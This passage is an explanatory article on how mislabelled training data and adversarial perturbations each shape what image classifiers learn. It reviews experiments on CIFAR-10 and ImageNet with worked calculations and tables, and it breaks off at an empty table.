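# Mislabelled natural data and adversarial perturbations: how much each shapes what a classifier learns

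## Wrong labels and adversarial perturbations as two influences on training

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "horse". Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example pictures, so the classifier can learn to use any pattern that regularly accompanies a label in those examples.

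Researchers can alter training examples in two ways. They can attach a wrong label, such as "horse" for a photograph of a frog. Or they can add a faint pattern that most people would never notice, computed to make an already trained classifier answer "horse". In the best-known experiments they do both to the whole training set, so the frog photograph has both the pattern and the label for "horse". A person would find nearly every label in such a set wrong, yet a new classifier trained only on this set can sort ordinary photographs far better than chance. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) measured 63.3% accuracy in one such experiment, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. The wrong labels and the faint patterns push the classifier toward different answers, and the question is how much each affects what it learns.

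### Classifiers, data and the decision boundary

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, usually scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for each label and returns the most probable label.

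Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels attached to the training images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attached label. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The loss is calculated from the attached label even when that label is wrong, so if a frog photograph is labelled "horse", training raises the probability of "horse".

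Researchers want a classifier that works on pictures it has never seen. Ideally, they would minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution of natural pictures and their labels, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains. They have only a finite sample from that distribution, so they train on one part of the sample, the training data, and measure accuracy on a separate part, the test data. A classifier generalises if it does well on the test data. In the experiments on wrong labels and perturbations, the test data stay clean and correctly labelled, whatever the experimenters do to the training data.

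A classifier also divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the label changes. Neural networks, which are layered programs, do most image classification. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe these networks' decision boundaries as far from a typical photograph in nearly every randomly chosen direction, but very close in a few special directions. Random noise therefore has to be strong to change the label, while a tiny change in one of those special directions is enough.

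### Measuring the size of a change

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three common measures of a perturbation's size, called norms. For example, if a perturbation changes the pixels of a four-pixel grey picture from 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.20, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.90, the differences are 0, 0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed: 2.
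- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value: 0.04.

The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. An L0 limit allows drastic changes to a few pixels, while an L∞ limit allows a slight change to every pixel. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture change by 4/255, about four steps on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary image files, the L∞ norm of the change is only 0.016, but its L2 norm is 0.87. *Perturbation size*, written ε, is the upper limit on a perturbation in the chosen norm, so it means little unless the norm is known. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these norms measures human perception perfectly.

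### Computing a perturbation toward a chosen label

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed from a trained classifier so as to raise its score for a chosen label. That chosen label is the *target label*. The classifier that supplies the computation is the *source classifier*, and in this line of work it has trained on clean, correctly labelled data. (Many attacks have no target and settle for any wrong answer, but experiments that reuse the perturbed pictures as training data need to know which label each perturbation points to.)

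The computation turns ordinary training around. In training, the picture stays fixed and the classifier's internal numbers change. To make a perturbation, one holds the classifier fixed and changes the picture. For each pixel value the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. With x for the picture, t for the target label and L for the loss, the one-step method is

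x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t)).

Each value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever makes the target label more probable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) in an untargeted form, which uses a plus sign to raise the loss on the correct label. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version as one gradient descent step toward the image that best fits label t within the L∞ limit.

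If the four-pixel picture from above has the gradient −2, 0.5, 1 and −0.1, and ε is 0.04, the step adds 0.04 to the first and last pixels and subtracts 0.04 from the middle two. If the loss is roughly linear over this step, it falls by 0.04 × (2 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.144. Every pixel's change lowers the loss, so the total effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. For 3,072 values, the ratio between the two is about 55, which partly explains why random noise affects classifiers much less than adversarial perturbations do.

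A network is only approximately linear, so the gradient at the starting picture soon goes stale. *Projected gradient descent* deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the multi-step form of the one-step method. In its targeted version each round does the following:

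xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, t)) ).

Here α is the length of each step and Π is the projection, which returns the picture to within distance ε of the original if a step takes it outside. Under an L∞ limit, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.04, a pixel that began at 0.70 must stay between 0.66 and 0.74, so if a step takes it to 0.65, the projection moves it back to 0.66. Under an L2 limit, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 steps of length ε/10, which could move the picture as far as 10ε from the original without the projection.

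The procedure's starting point seems to have little effect on how strong a perturbation it finds. Mądry and colleagues ran an untargeted version from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and the final losses for any one picture clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the limit would be, so a given photograph has a great many different perturbations of about equal strength.

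### Four training conditions

A training photograph of a frog can have a right or wrong label, with or without an adversarial perturbation, which gives four combinations.

| Condition | Picture | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, no perturbation | frog | frog |
| Wrong label, no perturbation | frog | horse |
| Original label, perturbation present | frog, perturbed toward "horse" | frog |
| Wrong label, perturbation present | frog, perturbed toward "horse" | horse |

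The baseline is ordinary training on clean pictures with correct labels. Training on clean pictures with wrong labels shows the effect of mislabelling alone. The other two conditions use perturbed pictures, such as a frog perturbed towards "horse". The label matches only the visible content if the picture is still labelled "frog", and only the perturbation if it is relabelled "horse".

*Perturbation learning* means training a new classifier from scratch on perturbed inputs labelled with their target classes, then testing it on clean, correctly labelled data. The name comes from *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). The *carrier*, the input to which the perturbation is added, is usually a natural image, but some experiments use random noise, which has no visible content that could conflict with the label.

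The way experimenters choose target labels affects how much the carrier's own content reveals about the label. Under *random relabelling*, they draw each target label at random, so the content gives almost no information about it. Ilyas and colleagues draw from all the classes, which leaves roughly one CIFAR-10 label in ten correct by chance. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, draw from only the nine wrong classes, so a visible frog still rules out the label "frog". Under *deterministic relabelling*, the original class determines the target, for example as the next class in order. Every frog is then labelled "horse", so the carrier's content reliably predicts a wrong class.

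When relabelling is deterministic, the classifier's predictions on clean test data show which influence outweighs the other. Suppose that visible frogs were always labelled "horse" in training. If the trained classifier labels a clean test photograph of a frog "horse", it has learned to pair visible frogs with the wrong label, and the mislabelled natural content has outweighed the perturbations on that input. If it labels the photograph "frog", the perturbations have outweighed the natural content, because only the perturbations computed toward "frog" came with that label in training.

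Accuracy alone doesn't show how much the wrong labels influenced the classifier. Suppose each class was relabelled as the next one in order, and 45% of the classifier's answers are correct. The other 55% may all be the next class or may be scattered over all the remaining classes, and only the first pattern would show the influence of the wrong labels. When the relabelling is random, pictures of frogs carry many different labels, so they don't teach the classifier a consistent wrong answer. Accuracy well above chance then shows that the classifier learned something useful from the perturbations, but they had little competing influence to overcome. Any result also applies only to a particular perturbation size ε, because a large enough perturbation will obscure any picture.

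Another measure is *prediction agreement*, the share of inputs on which two classifiers give the same label. Unlike accuracy, it includes inputs that both classifiers get wrong in the same way, such as a frog that the source classifier and the new classifier both label as a cat. *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* includes a theorem about agreement with a classifier trained on clean data. The earlier paper by Kumano and colleagues derives a formula for a simple network, with a separate term for each of the two influences.

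### Frog, horse and cat

Kumano and colleagues illustrate perturbation learning with three pictures. A source classifier trains on a frog labelled "frog", a horse labelled "horse" and a cat labelled "cat". The experimenter uses this classifier to compute a perturbation for each picture, then builds a new training set in which each picture is perturbed toward another class and given that class's label. The frog is now labelled "horse", the horse "cat" and the cat "frog". The pictures look unchanged to a person, and all three labels are wrong.

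A second classifier now trains on this set, without access to the source classifier or the clean pictures. Two rules would fit the set with 100% accuracy. One uses the visible animal and labels frogs "horse", horses "cat" and cats "frog". The other uses only the perturbation. Training accuracy cannot distinguish these rules, but a clean photograph of a new frog can. The first rule would label it "horse", while the second would label it "frog", provided that an ordinary frog photograph contains something resembling the perturbation toward "frog".

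The same paper then extends the set so that each animal appears with both of the other labels. A visible frog appears once with the label "horse" and once with "cat", and the perturbation matches the label each time. A rule based on the visible animal no longer fits the labels, but one based on the perturbation still does. This is a small example of random relabelling, and it shows why one would expect perturbation learning to be easier under random relabelling than under deterministic relabelling.

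A *non-robust feature* is a pattern that predicts the class in natural data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues define this precisely for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f that turns a picture into a number, and it is useful if the average of y · f(x) over natural data is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary applies the worst permitted perturbation to each picture. For example, a feature that averages 0.3 on the +1 class and −0.3 on the −1 class is useful. If a permitted perturbation can shift it by 0.5 in either direction, the adversary can lower the average of y · f(x) to −0.2, so the feature is non-robust.

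The *feature hypothesis* is that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class in natural data. If this is right, a perturbation toward "frog", which looks like noise to a person, contains features also found in clean frog photographs. The hypothesis does not have to apply to every perturbation. Crawford and colleagues distinguish perturbations that use such features from those that exploit a flaw in one particular classifier.

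### Adversarial training and training with noisy labels

Perturbation learning is easy to confuse with adversarial training, which also trains on perturbed pictures. Adversarial training keeps the original labels. At each step the procedure computes fresh perturbations against the classifier as it then stands, choosing them to raise the loss on the correct label, and adjusts the classifier to answer correctly all the same. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

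minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the classifier's internal numbers, y for the correct label and δ for any perturbation within the limit. The aim is robustness, meaning accuracy under attack, and their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. A recent variant appears in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which combines the ordinary loss on clean pictures with a penalty for any difference between the answers on the clean and the perturbed version, using ten steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 4/255. In perturbation learning, by contrast, the perturbations come once from a finished source classifier, the label changes along with the picture, and nobody expects the result to resist attack.

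*Label noise* means wrong labels on some or all of the training data, whatever their cause. Research on training with noisy labels usually deals with data in which only some of the labels are wrong, and Kumano and colleagues give 20% as an example. If a fifth of the frog photographs in a ten-class set are relabelled at random from the other nine classes, "frog" still accounts for 80% of the labels on frogs and each other class for about 2%. The correct label is still by far the most common, so a classifier that learns the majority label does well. Perturbation learning removes that majority. When target labels are drawn only from the wrong classes, no frog is labelled "frog", and under deterministic relabelling all frogs have the same wrong label.

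## Experiments with wrong labels on unperturbed images

When an unperturbed photograph of a frog is labelled "horse", nothing in the picture supports that label. A network can memorise the label without learning anything that applies to other pictures, or it can keep predicting "frog" because many similar pictures are labelled correctly. Experiments since 2016 have found both behaviours, often at different stages of the same training run.

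### Labels drawn entirely at random

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing their settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small learned filters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the same settings and the true labels, it also reached 100% training accuracy but classified 85.75% of the test photographs correctly. Perfect training accuracy therefore did not show that the network had learned to recognise anything.

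On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without being tuned for the task. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images of random noise, and the loss started to fall sooner on these than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do, which makes it easier to assign them different labels.

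These results undercut the common explanation that classifiers generalise because their architecture is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. *Rademacher complexity* measures this limit by how closely, on average, an architecture can match random labels of +1 and −1. A network that can fit any such labels scores close to the maximum of 1, so the measure puts no useful bound on its test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the experiment shows only that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks fail to generalise.

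Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. They replaced each label with a random class at a set probability, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, while test error climbed steadily to 90%, the error rate of guessing. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) reviews several studies and concludes that memorising label noise significantly lowers test performance in typical settings. Later theorists have used the term "benign overfitting" for the less usual cases where a model fits noisy data perfectly and loses little test accuracy.

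### What memorising networks do on new pictures

Two networks that have memorised the same random labels could still share some hidden rule, such as copying the label of the most similar training picture. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this with 20 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting values. All 20 trained on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, and by the end they agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On test pictures, they became more confident as training went on but also disagreed more with one another. For a given test picture, the 20 networks' predictions were spread evenly over the classes. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on new pictures. So if separately trained networks agree on unseen pictures, their training labels probably contained some pattern they could learn.

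Attri and Guth also found that networks don't memorise each picture independently of the rest. They counted how often a network had to see each picture before it fitted 95% of the labels, and the count followed the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of training pictures. For random labels, a was 34.7 and b about 75,000, which gives about 59 viewings per picture for 3,125 pictures but only 36 for 50,000. Adding pictures made each one quicker to memorise, even though the labels were unrelated. The same held when the pictures were random pixels, at least with a fixed batch size (the number of pictures averaged in each training step), so shared image content can't be the whole explanation. They did not establish the mechanism, and they tested only one family of small networks.

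Networks can also learn something useful from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks trained first on random labels and then on new images with real labels. The first stage sometimes sped up the second and sometimes hurt it, when later layers had become too specialised. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies reasoning tasks instead of images. Its models memorised wrong labels by slightly shifting the activity of units already used for the general solution, and they kept their general ability.

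### Easy patterns before memorised labels

Correct and wrong labels affect a network's training differently. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a simple network from 100 different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. On real data, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong. The examples in random data differed much less in difficulty. This suggests that some real images fit simple patterns that a network finds almost at once.

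They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before accuracy on the training labels was high, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed this memorisation with little loss of accuracy on real data.

Later work has confirmed this order and identified a mechanism for it. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) summarises a 2020 study by Liu and colleagues that found two phases. Early on, correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient, and the network gives the true class even for many training pictures whose labels are wrong. Later it memorises the wrong labels and stops giving the true class for those pictures. Arpit and colleagues also reported that networks needed more passes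 to fit noise as the dataset grew, but Attri and Guth found that they needed fewer. The two teams used different networks and training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

### Many wrong labels for each correct one

Corrupting more labels, as Zhang and colleagues did, both added wrong labels and removed correct ones, so their test error combined the two effects. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) separated these effects by keeping every correctly labelled example and adding α randomly labelled examples for each. At α = 100 on MNIST, about 11 labels in every 101 are correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random.

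A convolutional network still reached 91% test accuracy under those conditions. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, an 18-layer network's top five predictions included the true class for 70% of the test images. Simpler models were less accurate. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40% on MNIST at α = 100.

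This tolerance required a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. The training set at α = 50 therefore contained 510,000 examples, most of them repeats of the same pictures with new random labels. For a given amount of training data, clean labels always gave better results.

Wrong labels do the most harm on pictures that resemble the test pictures. Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, to the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy fell about half as far as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Adding randomly labelled white noise had no noticeable effect.

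### Why random errors cancel and systematic errors do not

Cross-entropy has a simple gradient that explains much of this. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. For a single picture, a training step pushes up the score of the attached label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that label. It pushes every other score down in proportion to that class's own probability. Averaged over many similar pictures, the push on class k is

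qₖ − pₖ,

where qₖ is the share of those pictures labelled k. The score rises if the label is more common than the network predicts and falls if it is less common.

Suppose a ten-class training set contains 1,000 frog photographs so alike that the network treats them as the same image. The network starts by giving each class a probability of 0.1. In both cases below, 600 of the labels are wrong. The wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes in the first case and are all "horse" in the second.

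| Class | Labels, random errors | Push | Labels, systematic errors | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frog | 400 | +0.30 | 400 | +0.30 |
| horse | about 67 | −0.03 | 600 | +0.50 |
| each of the other eight | about 67 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.10 |

With random errors, a frog photograph labelled "horse" raises the score for "horse", but those labelled "cat", "ship" or any other class lower it. These effects nearly cancel, while the 400 correct labels all raise the score for "frog". With systematic errors, the 600 wrong labels all raise the score for "horse", and they outnumber the correct ones. The scores stop changing once the predicted probabilities match the label shares. The network's top answer is then "frog", with 40% probability, when the errors are random and "horse", with 60%, when they are systematic, although the number of wrong labels is the same.

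A classifier can tolerate more wrong labels when they are spread over more classes. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) uses the term *spread* for the number of wrong classes that can be assigned to images of a given true class. If a share α of the labels is wrong, divided evenly over s classes, the correct label remains the most common as long as 1 − α is greater than α/s, or α < s/(s + 1). For ten classes with fully random errors, s is 9 and the limit is 90%. The limit is 75% with three possible wrong classes and 50% with one.

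Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove the result for random errors in a form that also covers ambiguous pictures. Let pₖ now stand for the true probability that a picture belongs to class k, and K for the number of classes. The share of labels k on such pictures is

qₖ = α/(K − 1) + (1 − α − α/(K − 1)) · pₖ.

With ten classes and α = 0.6, this becomes qₖ = 0.067 + 0.333 · pₖ. A blurred picture that is a frog with probability 0.7 and a cat with probability 0.3 would get the label "frog" 30% of the time, "cat" 17% and each of the other eight classes 7%. The noise flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so the most common label is still the best answer. This holds when the coefficient of pₖ is positive, that is, when α < (K − 1)/K.

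Systematic errors can change the order. Suppose 40% of each class gets the next class's label, and a picture is a frog with probability 0.6 and a horse with probability 0.4. Its label will be "frog" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and "horse" with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. "Horse" is the more likely label even though fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the 50% limit is reliable only for pictures whose class is clear.

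The theorem assumes that a classifier's probabilities converge to the true label proportions as the data grow. A network that memorises a finite training set fits individual labels instead, which is why Zhang and colleagues saw test error rise well before 90% corruption. But in Priebe and colleagues' own experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks lost accuracy slowly until the noise approached the limit, which was 90% for random errors and 50% for next-class errors. Rolnick and colleagues also skewed noise towards particular wrong classes, and accuracy fell little until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

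Cancellation is never exact in practice, because each training step averages over a limited batch. With 20 random labels per correct one, a batch of 128 pictures contains only about six reliably labelled ones. The gradients from the rest leave a random remainder, which shrinks relative to the useful signal as batches get larger. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made training more tolerant of noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by changing the loss function, accuracy no longer fell as α rose.

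Random relabelling of perturbed images exceeds the 90% limit if the labels come only from the nine wrong classes, because every label is then wrong. In Priebe and colleagues' formula, α is then 1 and the coefficient of pₖ becomes −1/9, which reverses the order of the classes.

### Error rates in real datasets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how often labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example that was checked, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. The results for four of the image collections follow.

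| Test set | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The average error rate across all ten datasets, which also include text and audio, was 3.3%. This is a lower bound, since nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag. Most of the errors were systematic confusions between related classes. By the reasoning above, such errors narrow the correct label's margin over the most common wrong label more than random errors do, though at these rates the margin usually stays wide.

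More thorough audits have found more errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the ImageNet validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and 3.8% show none from any ImageNet class, so part of the problem is that a single label can't describe some images. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports a mislabelling rate of 8.09% for 30,908 records from ReImageNet, a corrected version of ImageNet, counting an original label as wrong if it differs from the corrected one.

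Label error rates are higher still in test sets built from images that models tend to get wrong, since some of those images are "hard" only because their labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a true error rate of 32% among 301 images from ImageNet-Hard, one such test set. Two automated judges together flagged only 17%. By contrast, *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents 3.1 million images photographed under controlled conditions, reports that an inspection of 63,936 of them found 25 with unexpected objects, or about 0.04%.

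Human errors also differ from random ones in which images they affect. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain the CIFAR training images relabelled by people. Networks memorised the human mistakes more easily than artificial ones at the same noise rate. The study's explanation is that people make mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images, where the wrong label partly fits.

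### Memorised wrong labels make a classifier easier to fool

A network that memorises the label "horse" for one frog photograph will probably also give that label to pictures in some region around it. An attacker may then be able to fool the network by changing another frog photograph slightly, so that it falls within that region. Arpit and colleagues saw early signs of this. The share of held-out pictures that had a differently classified input very close by rose sharply as networks moved from learning patterns to fitting wrong labels.

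Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, tested the idea on a fully controlled problem. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to either a single image of a handwritten 0 or a single image of a 1. Then they flipped some of the labels, trained a network until it fit those too, and attacked it with projected gradient descent at an L∞ limit of 64/255.

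With very little added noise, the images of each digit were almost identical, so the network couldn't memorise the flipped labels, and both its test error and its error under attack stayed low. With more noise, it could distinguish individual images and fitted every label. At one noise level, test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates while error under attack rose sharply. On the full MNIST dataset, error under attack also rose much faster than test error as the share of random labels grew.

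In the network's internal representation, most of the perturbed 0s that it misclassified as 1s lay close to training 0s mislabelled "1". Stopping training early made attacks less successful. After 20 steps, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the flipped ones, and attacks succeeded much less often than after 160 steps, when it had fitted every label. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that predict a number instead of a class. As training error fell, ordinary prediction error rose only slightly, while average error under attack rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The best point to stop training was much earlier for robustness than for ordinary accuracy.

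### A theorem on label noise and adversarial risk

Sanyal and colleagues also proved that fitting noisy labels must create vulnerability if the data fall into dense clumps, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the need for such clumps. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are two classes, and a true rule gives every picture its correct label. (With more classes, the result weakens by a constant factor.)
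- The m training pictures are independent draws from the natural distribution, and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others.
- The classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Its architecture and training method can be anything.
- Some region C of the space of pictures has probability μ(C) above zero, and N balls of radius ρ/2 are enough to cover it.

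*Adversarial risk* at distance ρ is the probability that a new picture has some input within ρ of it to which the classifier gives a label other than the picture's true one. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that this risk is at least μ(C)/4 once

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) · η)) · log(2N/δ).

If 100 balls cover all the data, 5% of labels are wrong and δ is 0.01, about 158,000 training images are enough to leave at least a quarter of new images open to attack, however few mistakes the classifier makes on unperturbed images.

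The proof uses the fact that any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart. One mislabelled training picture in a ball makes every other picture of the same true class in that ball vulnerable, since an attacker can move it onto the mislabelled one. It remains to show that enough balls contain a mislabelled training picture. Suppose a ball holds 1% of all pictures, all of one class, and 5% of labels are wrong. Each training picture then has a 0.05% chance of landing in the ball with a wrong label. The chance that none does is 61% after 1,000 training pictures but only 0.7% after 10,000. Some balls hold too few pictures for this argument to work, so Paleka and Sanyal use only the denser ones, which still cover much of the region.

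The theorem's weak point is N, the number of balls, which grows exponentially with d when the data spread through a d-dimensional space. The authors roughly estimate that the theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training pictures to account for the effect that Sanyal and colleagues measured with about 50,000 pictures from MNIST. A better proof can't close this gap without further assumptions, as Paleka and Sanyal show by constructing a case in which the training points lie so far apart that a classifier can fit exponentially many of them, wrong labels included, with almost no adversarial risk. The classifier follows the true rule everywhere except in a tiny region around each mislabelled point.

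When real networks learn a mislabelled picture, they evidently change their answers beyond its immediate surroundings. The authors suggest that the affected area is wide, especially in directions where no natural pictures lie, so many correctly classified pictures end up close to it. They prove that this can happen in a two-dimensional example. For networks with one hidden layer, they only conjecture that a number of pictures polynomial in the dimension and the network's size would be enough.

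Another experiment compared random label errors with human ones. A 34-layer network was trained to fit the human labels of CIFAR-10N, about 9% of which are wrong, and of CIFAR-100N, about 40% of which are wrong. Other copies were trained on the original labels or on labels with random errors at the same rates. Under L∞ attacks, random errors reduced robustness more than human errors did on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. Human errors tend to fall on unusual images with few others nearby, so fitting them leaves less of the data vulnerable to attack, even though networks memorise them more easily.

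Wrong labels can explain only part of classifiers' ordinary vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Sanyal and colleagues say that classifiers are far easier to fool in practice than memorised label noise alone would make them, and they name the network's learned representation as a second cause. A source classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels to memorise, and if human errors at a rate of 9% barely change its robustness, most of the perturbations computed from it probably exploit something other than memorised errors.

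## Experiments with wrong labels on perturbed images

If the feature hypothesis is right, a new classifier should be able to learn about ordinary photographs from perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with perturbation learning, in which each picture has a perturbation and the wrong label that matches it.

### CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet

They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". It had four steps:

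1. They trained a source classifier, a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, on clean pictures with correct labels.
2. They gave every training picture a target label. In one version this was a random class, drawn from all the classes with equal probability. In the other it was the next class in order, with the last class moving to the first.
3. They perturbed each picture toward its target with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The L2 limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, and each step had length 0.1.
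4. They replaced the original labels with the target labels, trained a new network from scratch and tested it on clean, correctly labelled pictures.

An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each number by 0.009, or about two steps on the 256-level brightness scale. Attacks of that size still reduced an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy to zero.

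| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, deterministic relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious because its classes are so uneven, with "dog" covering 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes. If each of those 203 has the same number of test pictures, always answering "dog" would give 58%. But training on either relabelled set would not bias a network towards "dog". Random relabelling makes all nine labels about equally common, and deterministic relabelling puts "dog" only on the pictures of one much smaller class. Both scores are therefore good evidence of learning, although 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet is not directly comparable with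 43.7% on CIFAR-10.

The accuracies were measured at the end of training rather than at its best point, because held-out pictures from a relabelled set also have wrong labels and can't be used to decide when to stop training. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test pictures for the same ten classes. Accuracy was 55% after random relabelling and 44% after deterministic relabelling. Both figures were higher than the usual relationship between the two test sets would predict, so the results probably don't depend on peculiarities of the original test set.

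### Why deterministic relabelling lowers accuracy

In both relabelled sets, the perturbation always matches the label. The sets differ in how well the visible content predicts the label, and cross-entropy can measure that difference. A network that gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1 has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The table shows the lowest average loss a network could reach if it could use only the visible class of object and couldn't memorise individual pictures.

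| Target labels | Labels on frog pictures | Lowest loss from visible content |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from all ten classes | 10% each | 2.30 |
| Random, from the nine wrong classes | 11.1% for each wrong class | 2.20 |
| Deterministic | all "horse" | 0 |

Under random relabelling, the network has to learn from the perturbations or memorise. Under deterministic relabelling, it can also learn to predict "horse" from the visible frog. It then learns less from the perturbation, because the push on a label's score shrinks as the network becomes more confident in that label. If the visible frog is enough for the network to give "horse" a probability of 0.95, the push has fallen from 0.9 to 0.05, and training does little more to teach it the perturbation.

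On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.6 percentage points lower under deterministic relabelling than under random relabelling. Ilyas and colleagues also measured the influence of the visible content more directly by counting how often the network trained on deterministic labels assigned a clean test image to the class after its true one.

They then repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained source classifier. Such a classifier is still 70.9% accurate under attacks with the same L2 limit, so the perturbations computed from it often fail to change its prediction and should contain few patterns that reliably match the target label. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

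| Source classifier | True class | Next class | All eight other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
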